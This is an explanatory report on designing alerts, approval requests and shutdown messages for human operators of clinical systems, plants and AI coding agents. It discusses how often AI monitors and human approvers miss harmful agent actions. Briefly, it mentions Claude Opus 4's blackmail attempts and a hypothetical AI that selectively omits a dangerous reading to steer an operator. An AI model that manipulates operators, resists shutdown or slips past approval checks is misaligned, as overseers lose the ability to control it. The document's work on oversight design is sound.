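Most Chrome users in the redesign study saw at most one connection warning a month, while doctors can see dozens of alerts in a day. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that on days when doctors saw an alert about a heart failure trial, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

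*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about potentially harmful drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and noted that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

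An override can be appropriate, because a doctor may have good reason to prescribe both drugs and monitor the patient. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. People often blame "alert fatigue" for overrides, but Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined.

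Clinicians' knowledge of a patient can strongly affect whether they accept an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. Calculated from the published counts, the acceptance rate was 96% for patients with no record of taking such painkillers before and 40% for patients with one. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. The study doesn't show whether they were right, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large difference between patients.

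### Randomised tests of alert wording

NYU Langone Health, a hospital network in New York, has tested alert wording in randomised trials. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert that prompted nurses to order flu vaccinations. Nurses accepted the original version only 2% of the time. In interviews, they often said they thought ordering the vaccine was outside their role, so the team wrote a version stating that nurses could order it without a doctor's signature.

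The trial randomly assigned about 4,000 patients to the old or new alert text. The old alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial randomised patients, not nurses, so nurses probably saw both texts, which may have hidden some of the effect.

The team then noticed that nurses didn't realise a dismissed alert would return the next time they filed their notes. It removed the "dismiss" button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or explain why not, and the alert's frequency fell to 8.4 times per patient per day. Letting nurses postpone the alert, and switching it off in places such as the surgical recovery unit, reduced this to 7.3. These changes were not randomised, but such a large drop is unlikely to be a coincidence.

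Vaccination compliance at discharge did not improve, going from 90.8% during the wording trial to 87.7% and 89.0% after the later changes. The redesign therefore spared nurses many interruptions but did not get more patients vaccinated. These figures also show how misleading an acceptance rate can be. If an alert appears 23 times a day and the nurse orders the vaccine at the end of the second day, the nurse has accepted 1 of 46 alerts, or about 2%, even though the patient gets the vaccine.

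A second set of trials tested a reminder for doctors to counsel patients who smoke. One text mentioned the extra revenue from counselling, another presented counselling as part of good care, and another appealed to the institution's policy. The researchers randomised whole practices and added images in the second round. In the third round, every practice got the revenue text.

| Text in the first two rounds | Accepted before the trial | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (revenue text for all) |
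|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 26% | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| Good care | 21% | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Institution's policy | 21% | 25% | 24% | 20% |

Austrian and colleagues found no significant differences between the texts, but practices varied so much that the trial could have missed a large effect. In the first round, with 25% acceptance for the policy text, the results are compatible with anything from about 14% to 36% for the revenue text.

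Acceptance in the policy group rose by about four points when the policy text appeared and fell back when the revenue text replaced it. Neither of the other groups rose similarly. This might be a small effect of appealing to an institution's rules, but the published analysis compares groups with one another and doesn't test each group against its own earlier rate. The network also reorganised its practices during the trials, which could have produced the same pattern. This possibility is worth testing properly, because shutdown messages often get their authority from site rules.

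*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* quotes an earlier claim from NYU Langone that changing the text of a tobacco prompt significantly increased prescriptions. That claim may refer to a different test, or it may cover only prescriptions, while the later trials also counted counselling and referrals. The later trials don't support a general claim that rewording the prompt works.

### More recent trials

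*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined why another NYU Langone trial failed. The trial tested prompts designed with help from clinicians to discourage overly intensive diabetes treatment in older people. A pilot at two clinics had improved adherence to the guidelines by about five percentage points, but the full trial found no significant difference from usual care after 6, 12 or 18 months.

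Clinicians left 764 comments on about 67,000 alerts. In 308 comments they disagreed with the guideline, in 203 they objected that the alert didn't fit their work (for instance, because it had reached the wrong person), and in 69 they cited the patient's preferences. Clearer wording might have persuaded a few of those who disagreed, but it couldn't have redirected an alert that had reached the wrong person. Only about 1% of alerts drew a comment, so the clinicians who commented may not be typical. The odds of a clinician acting on an alert were 32% lower when other alerts appeared during the same visit.

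Prompts combined with feedback can still change what doctors do. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a 2023 trial by Adusumalli and colleagues with 158 primary care clinicians. A prompt that asked for an active choice about statins, together with monthly feedback comparing clinicians with their colleagues, raised statin prescribing by 5.5 percentage points. The trial can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the feedback.

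There is less evidence on the wording of alerts from predictive models. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts based on an algorithm that recommends a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections. Ten preferred an opt-in design, and seven preferred a recommendation linked to evidence. The study measured preferences rather than decisions about real patients, and each pair of alerts differed in several ways. Clinicians might also prefer a design that changes their behaviour less, as the nurses at NYU Langone might have preferred to keep the "dismiss" button.

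In the same researchers' survey of 57 clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but 44% said so for critically ill ones. If this carries over to operators, they may be least willing to follow an AI system when the stakes are highest.

### Habituation and the cry-wolf effect

Habituation makes people respond less to a message after seeing it many times, even if it is always right. People also respond less when more of the warnings are false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Many systems produce both effects, and false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the alarm seems quite accurate.

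Suppose a plant's software checks a reactor 10,000 times, and there is a fault in 1 check out of 100. The alarm sounds in 90% of the checks with a fault and 10% of the checks without one.

1. There is a fault in 100 checks. The alarm sounds in 90 of them and misses 10.
2. There is no fault in 9,900 checks. The alarm sounds in 990 of them.
3. The operator hears 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are real, or 1 in 12.

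Most alarms are false because faults are rare. Detecting every fault would hardly help, since only 1 alarm in 11 would then be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make almost half the alarms real (90 of 189).

A new operator who hears this alarm will probably check the gauge and find nothing wrong. There is about a 50% chance that the first eight alarms will all be false. The operator learns from each false alarm that checking takes effort and that dismissing the alarm would have done no harm. Eventually the operator may dismiss alarms without reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts this way and miss the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study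 in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. Busier wards could partly explain that difference.

Ignoring such an alarm can even be reasonable. There are 11 false alarms for every real one, so an operator who can't check them should obey them all only if a missed fault is more than 11 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If it is 10 times as bad, as in the earlier example of two wordings, ignoring every alarm does slightly less harm than obeying every one. If a fault could kill people, the operator should obey even though most of the alarms are false.

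### What better wording can repair

Suppose the operator has grown so used to false alarms that they now follow only 20% of all alarms, roughly the rate at which clinicians accept drug interaction alerts. The designers could word the message more forcefully or add a reading that helps the operator tell real faults from false ones. The response rates below are invented.

| Message | Real alarms followed | False alarms followed | Faults dealt with, of 100 | Needless shutdowns |
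|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 18 | 198 |
| More insistent | 40% | 40% | 36 | 396 |
| With a useful reading | 80% | 10% | 72 | 99 |

The insistent message doubles both the number of faults dealt with and the number of needless shutdowns, which give the operator more reason to distrust the next alarm. Adding the reading improves both results, but only if the system has such a reading and the operator still looks at the message. The message also has to be short. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that clinicians found one alert unclear, so the designers added reasons and clearer options. The next group found the new version too wordy, and the designers had to shorten it.

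Changing an alert's wording does not help if the alert goes to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked staff to verify the medicines a newly admitted patient took at home. It also appeared when outpatient staff, who were not treating the patient in hospital, opened the record.

An AI system that composes its own messages could vary them to interrupt the habit of clicking past. But operators would still learn that 11 out of 12 alarms are false, and they could no longer recognise a familiar message at a glance. It might be better to make messages look different according to how often they are right. Felt and colleagues kept the red background for malware and phishing warnings, partly because people might trust those warnings less if they confused them with the less reliable connection warnings.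 Similarly, a shutdown message that is nearly always right should look different from the routine alerts that operators have learned to dismiss.

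## Approval requests from AI agents

Software developers who work with AI agents can get as many interruptions as the doctors and nurses in the alert studies. An agent that writes code or operates a computer pauses before certain actions and sends an approval request, which is an escalation message that describes the action, then waits for a person to approve or refuse.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 deployed agent systems. One of the best documented systems is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) when Help Net Security published *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

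### What a typical request leaves out

Suppose a developer has asked an agent to repair a program. After a few minutes the agent stops and shows the command "python3 setup.py", with buttons to allow it once, always allow it or refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of a request that looks routine but is nearly impossible to judge, because approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The request leaves out:

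- which files the script will change or delete
- whether anyone could undo the changes
- why the agent wants to run it, and whether the task requires it
- what the agent has already done that might make the command dangerous

On some requests, users can press Ctrl+E to see an explanation of the command and its risk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). But Chrome users hardly ever asked for help with a connection warning, and a developer in the middle of a project may be no more likely to ask for an explanation.

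Even an accurate and complete description of the next step can mislead. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks harmless, so they would have to remember or look up the earlier step to see the problem.

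### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests, a figure the blog gu-log (2026) had quoted by March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the increase doesn't establish that people became less careful.

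A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness either. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and one who approves 97% is refusing some harmless ones. People who approve nearly every command can still be critical of the work. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users seem to engage more with plans, but they can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single harmless command. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

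To find out whether people approve requests carelessly, researchers need requests that they know are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

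If the testers refused ordinary commands about as rarely as Claude Code users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. So they were probably paying some attention, but they missed most of the dangerous commands. They had little to lose in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product.

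Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because there are so many. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

Developers describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters said they took more care when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

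Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with approval requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users of agents may hear about more incidents and also face more requests, which could explain this unexpected result.

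### How experience changes approval

An Anthropic study of Claude Code from February 2026 found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. By the time users had completed 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News, and they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work by the agent between two messages from the user.)

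Part of this shift comes from users changing their settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so users who wanted fewer requests had to change that themselves. The rise in interruptions also may not mean that experienced users are more watchful. Users who review each action can refuse a bad one, but those who have turned off the requests have to interrupt the agent, which is too late if it has already deleted a database.

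*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller, so easier work doesn't obviously explain the change. The paper interprets the change as habituation, but reviewers might also have learned which of an agent's mistakes to look for, and so needed fewer comments. Planting errors, as Anthropic planted commands, would help distinguish the two explanations.

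### Changing what the request contains

Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing different requests. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of them harmful, in scenarios like the one with the invoices.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
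|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last version stated just above the buttons that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approving would send it to the auditor. It did not call this a violation, so users still had to compare the consequence with their instructions.

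On the signal detection measures from the reactor example, these totals give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the consequence version. Bias rises from about −0.8 to −0.2. The consequence version therefore seems to have improved people's judgment, not only made them less ready to approve, whereas Chrome's redesign mostly raised compliance.

The evidence for the consequence statement itself is weaker. The log contained the same facts, and after statistical adjustment people approved harmful actions 7.9 percentage points less often with the statement than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions whichever screen they saw.

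Harmful actions are also much rarer in real work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and people respond at the same rates as in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence version would prevent about 3 harmful approvals and cause about 58 more refusals of harmless actions. Ignoring the nearly five extra hours of reading, the change is worthwhile if a harmful approval is more than about 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. Deleting a customer database is easily harmful enough to justify the change, but overwriting a temporary file isn't.

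The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct. In a separate test without human participants, the software that would generate them missed 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on 6 more. Someone who has learned to rely on the statements might approve one of these violations more readily than someone who has to read the log.

### An experiment on wording alone

None of these studies isolates the effect of wording. Hossain and colleagues changed the amount of information and its layout as well as the wording. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) showed people a caution with every permission question, so its results can't show whether the caution made any difference.

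Anthropic's experiment could easily become a test of wording. Testers would work through a long series of harmless requests before one dangerous command appeared, and chance would decide which of these versions they saw throughout:

1. The command alone.
2. The command and its effect in plain language ("This deletes the customer database").
3. The command, its effect and a risk label ("High risk: cannot be undone").
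4. The command, its effect and the agent's reason ("The old records are blocking the update").

Researchers would keep the buttons and layout the same. They would record refusals of harmless commands as well as dangerous ones, and would pay testers for finishing quickly but fine them for approving something harmful. An agent can describe its action wrongly, so some testers should see a reassuring description of a dangerous command. Otherwise, any wording that makes people trust the description would appear to work well.

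If about 14% of people refuse the dangerous command in the first version, researchers would need roughly 130 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 28%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 610 people per version. Hossain and colleagues had only 20 people per screen, which they could partly offset by collecting 12 decisions from each person. However, someone who sees six harmful actions in 12 is unlikely to develop the same habits as someone who sees one in a thousand.

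### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce the attention that approvals require is to let people approve a kind of action permanently. Users do this readily, and often too broadly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which is practically the same as allowing everything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that offers people narrower choices and reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and what the agent does with it. Its user study had only 16 participants.

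Agents can also group decisions, for example by asking for approval of a whole plan. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think about them. But an agent often discovers new steps as it works, which a plan approved at the start can't cover. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of once at the end.

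People can also set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had not already cleared. A third began by writing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The action descriptions were the same for all three groups.

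| | Every action shown | Screened by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests beyond the task that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules), which only postponed the decision. They then approved more than any other group. The 67% figure leaves out actions that their rules blocked or allowed automatically. With those included, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, although some of this group joined later without random assignment. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did.

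Screening out harmless requests did not by itself make people more likely to refuse the rest. Seven of the screened group's 10 requests went beyond the task, compared with 7 of 18 for people who saw everything. However, the session may have been too short to show a cry-wolf effect, because people who saw all 18 requests had little time to tire of them.

### Automatic screening

Since August 2026, automatic screening has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. According to Anthropic, this "auto mode" lets the agent read files and edit files within the project without approval. For riskier actions, a language model does a quick check and either clears the action or passes it on for a more careful check. If that second check blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

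The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. Although this result comes from a language model, it is a reason to test whether an agent's explanations also make human reviewers worse at judging its requests.

In Anthropic's early tests, the full check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 harmful ones that agents had attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If the measured rates applied to 1,000 requests of which 10 were harmful, the check would flag about 12, including 8 harmful ones. It would miss about 2 harmful actions, while people who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss about 9. If an operator saw only the flagged requests, a far smaller share would be false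 alarms than with the reactor alarm, which was right 1 time in 12.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

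Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and automatic review that they could barely inspect or control. Automatic review could at least report what it found. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes an automatic approver that judges a command from a record of its observed effects and gives a short reason for its decision. A similar record, if short enough to read, could help a person decide whether to approve a command such as "python3 setup.py".

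### Whether operators stay in practice

Someone who answers one request a week may be poorly prepared for it, because they may have forgotten what the agent is working on and the cases that reach them will be the hardest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the loss of human skills among the harms that agents may cause gradually.

However, answering routine requests is a poor way to learn to spot harmful ones. People improve their judgment by finding out when they were wrong, but a developer who approves a harmful command may not discover it until much later. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had answered more requests, mostly by approving them, caught fewer dangerous commands.

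That doesn't help an operator who has lost track of the agent's work. Reviewing plans and finished code might keep operators familiar with it, since people engage more with those than with single commands. Designers could also occasionally insert a dangerous-looking request that has no effect, as Anthropic did, and tell operators at once if they approved it. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and 1 in 100 is a test, the tests give the operator ten times as many chances to catch a dangerous request as real work does. Operators might assume that any alarming request is a test, but they would still have good reason to refuse it.

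## Rules and design principles for messages to operators

Makers of coding agents largely decide for themselves when and how to interrupt people, while designers of airliners, nuclear control rooms and chemical plants have to satisfy regulators and industry standards. Those standards cover what a message must contain and how many messages a person can handle, though they weren't written with AI systems that compose their own messages in mind.

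### Cockpit alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every cockpit alert to give the crew enough information to identify what is wrong and work out what to do about it, if anything. The rule, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), also ranks alerts by urgency.

| Level | When the crew must notice | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
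| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The FAA explained that this requirement replaced a 1977 rule that prescribed coloured lights.

The rule doesn't specify whether an alert should name the problem or the action to take. The accompanying FAA guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), isn't mandatory, but it mostly recommends naming the problem. A text alert should give the system, the location and the fault, for example "HYD", "L" and "LOW" for low pressure in the left hydraulic system. Pilots normally get the action from a checklist or training. The most urgent warnings, however, have to produce an immediate, almost instinctive response. According to the guidance, even these should identify the condition, with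 an instruction added in some cases. Yet one of its examples, "Climb, climb", names only the action. Pilots usually know the condition by then, because they have just heard "Traffic, traffic".

Some of the FAA's advice applies directly to shutdown messages. A spoken message should still make sense if the crew misses a word, so it shouldn't begin with "don't". An operator who misses the first word of "Don't stop reactor 2" hears the opposite instruction, which can't happen with "Keep reactor 2 running". The FAA advises against a voice that sounds tense or panicked, because crews from different cultures may misread it, and says the content should be enough by itself.

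An alert's rank doesn't depend on its accuracy, but designers must separately minimise false alerts, which come from a fault in the alerting system, and nuisance alerts, which occur when the system works as designed but issues an unnecessary alert. The crew must be able to silence a faulty alert, but not with a control they could press out of habit. An "Approve" button that appears in the same place 50 times a day encourages that habit.

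### Alarms in plants and nuclear control rooms

*Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm, and engineers should remove it from the alarm system. For each remaining alarm, they record the consequence it should prevent, the time available to respond and the action the operator should take. *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) explains that ISA's standard, ISA-18.2, is almost identical to the international one, IEC 62682. Many British plants use a guideline called EEMUA 191 instead.

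*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there.

Engineers can't define a response to a message that an AI system hasn't written yet. One solution would be to have the system choose actions only from a list that engineers have approved, and write only the explanation itself.

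The standards also limit how many alarms an operator should get. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects these limits, which apply to large plants with a central control room.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
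| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the number falls below five. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At a rate of one alarm every ten minutes, an operator would get about 72 in a 12-hour shift, only three or four of them high priority. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

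The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* notes that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. They are sensible starting points, but they were not derived from experiments. EEMUA (2024) has published a new edition of its guideline since the Safety Centre compiled its table.

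These limits don't transfer directly to AI agents, because a person can often answer an approval request in seconds. In the permissions experiment with a simulated day of actions, people who saw every request answered 18 in 142 seconds. Alarms at that rate would be a severe flood in a control room, but here people could click through the requests quickly. Setting a limit for approval requests will require measuring how people's judgment changes with the number of requests.

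Cutting alarms can also go too far. One of the two ISA authors worked at a company where he saw incidents after a well-known contractor removed critical alarms during a clean-up.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets no maximum alarm rate. Its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which are not legal requirements, advise designers to check whether they have reduced alarms enough by testing with operators, preferably in a simulator. The guidelines also recommend that an alarm message identify its source and priority and, on a screen, include the out-of-range reading. The limit for that reading and the immediate action should be easy to find, with a link to the full procedure.

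The NRC expects operators to confirm that an alarm is valid before they act, so it wants them to be able to see the readings behind it. The TCAS rule is almost the opposite, but control room operators usually have other instruments and more time.

Regulators allow for operators responding badly even to a good message. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary safety alarm that relies on an operator can reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. If a fault would otherwise cause an accident once in 20 years, the plant could claim at most that the alarm reduces this to once in 200 years. If that is still too often, the plant also needs other protection.

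### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and safety components of certain regulated products. A chemical plant isn't automatically covered. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

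- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

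These duties don't apply yet because the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe wording, but it affects what a message can require. A shutdown message from a high-risk system is an output, so the operator must be able to disregard it. A site rule to obey every such message would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Even the rule that pilots must follow TCAS has an exception for commands that would endanger the aircraft. A layout like that of Chrome's connection warning, with a prominent "Stop" button and a hidden link for refusing, might also be hard to defend.

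The requirement about automation bias is modest, because an operator can be aware of the bias and still be unable to tell that a particular message is wrong. Seeing the readings behind the message would probably help more.

Article 14 requires that stopping a system lead to a safe state. If a controller is a reactor's only protection against overheating, a button that just cuts the controller's power doesn't meet this requirement, and an operator would be right to hesitate before pressing it.

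### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

If an AI system writes its own messages, its developer's rules matter too. OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) and Anthropic's constitution (published in January 2026) describe how the two companies want their models to behave.

Both documents prohibit manipulation. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer people towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. The constitution tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

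The constitution lets companies that build products with Claude restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. Claude should also be sceptical when someone appeals to urgency or special authority. OpenAI's Model Spec has a more general default rule against misleading users, which an invented deadline would break.

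The two companies also handle disagreement similarly. Under the Model Spec, a model can point out that an instruction seems to conflict with a person's wider goals, but should then respect the person's decision. It must not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown. Claude can raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part, but it must not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown.

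Under either document, a model could tell an operator that stopping reactor 2 will spoil the batch, if that is true, but it could not list three true reasons to keep the reactor running and leave out the low coolant reading. This restriction matters because an operator who checked the three reasons would find nothing wrong with them. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that behavior, as the blackmail attempts by Claude Opus 4 showed.

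### Building a shutdown message

Suppose the coolant flow to reactor 2 falls to 48% of normal, and the vessel will reach its temperature limit in about six minutes. An AI system has to tell the operator.

An AI's message to an operator should start with what the AI has observed, for example "Reactor 2: coolant flow low, 48% of normal." This gives the location, the system and the fault, as the FAA's guidance recommends for text alerts, and includes the reading, as the NRC recommends.

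The action comes next, as in "Stop reactor 2." The HSE's principle that every alarm should have a defined response supports including the action, as does the NRC's advice on immediate actions. In the icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong condition messages, which is a reason to give the condition along with the action.

It is harder to decide whether a message should state the time left. ISA's process requires engineers to work out how long the operator has, but putting that time in the message is a further step, and none of the experiments described so far tested it in a shutdown message. In the hotel review experiment, a deadline made people rush more than they needed to. A statement such as "The vessel reaches its temperature limit in about 6 minutes" gives the operator the same information as a countdown and may cause less panic.

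The message could present the evidence as "Flow sensors A and B agree. Sensor C reads normal." This shows the operator which sensor disagrees and follows the NRC's advice to let operators see the readings behind an alarm. The system could then state its confidence, for example "Messages like this have been right 9 times in 10." Experimental support for this is mixed, as showing confidence helped pilots dealing with ice but didn't help people choosing between uncrewed vehicles. The confidence figure should come from a record of past messages, since a language model can write "90% certain" without any such record.

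The operator also needs to know the consequences of each possible mistake: "A needless stop spoils the batch. Running on without coolant could rupture the vessel." The ISA standard requires engineers to record the consequence of running on, but the consequence of a needless stop is easy to overlook. The closest experiment, on approval screens for AI agents, left it uncertain whether stating the consequence helps, and nobody seems to have tested such a statement in a shutdown message.

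Finally, the message should make clear who may decide. Over Überlingen, the Tupolev crew had two instructions and no clear rule about which came first. But the wording needs care, because reminding people that the decision was theirs led many of them to refuse in the beetle experiments. "You may stop the reactor without asking anyone" instead removes a reason for delay. A similar sentence made hardly any difference in the flu vaccination trial. The complete message is:

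> Reactor 2 coolant flow is low, at 48% of normal.
>
> Stop reactor 2. The vessel reaches its temperature limit in about 6 minutes.
>
> Flow sensors A and B show low flow, but sensor C reads normal. Messages like this have been right 9 times in 10.
>
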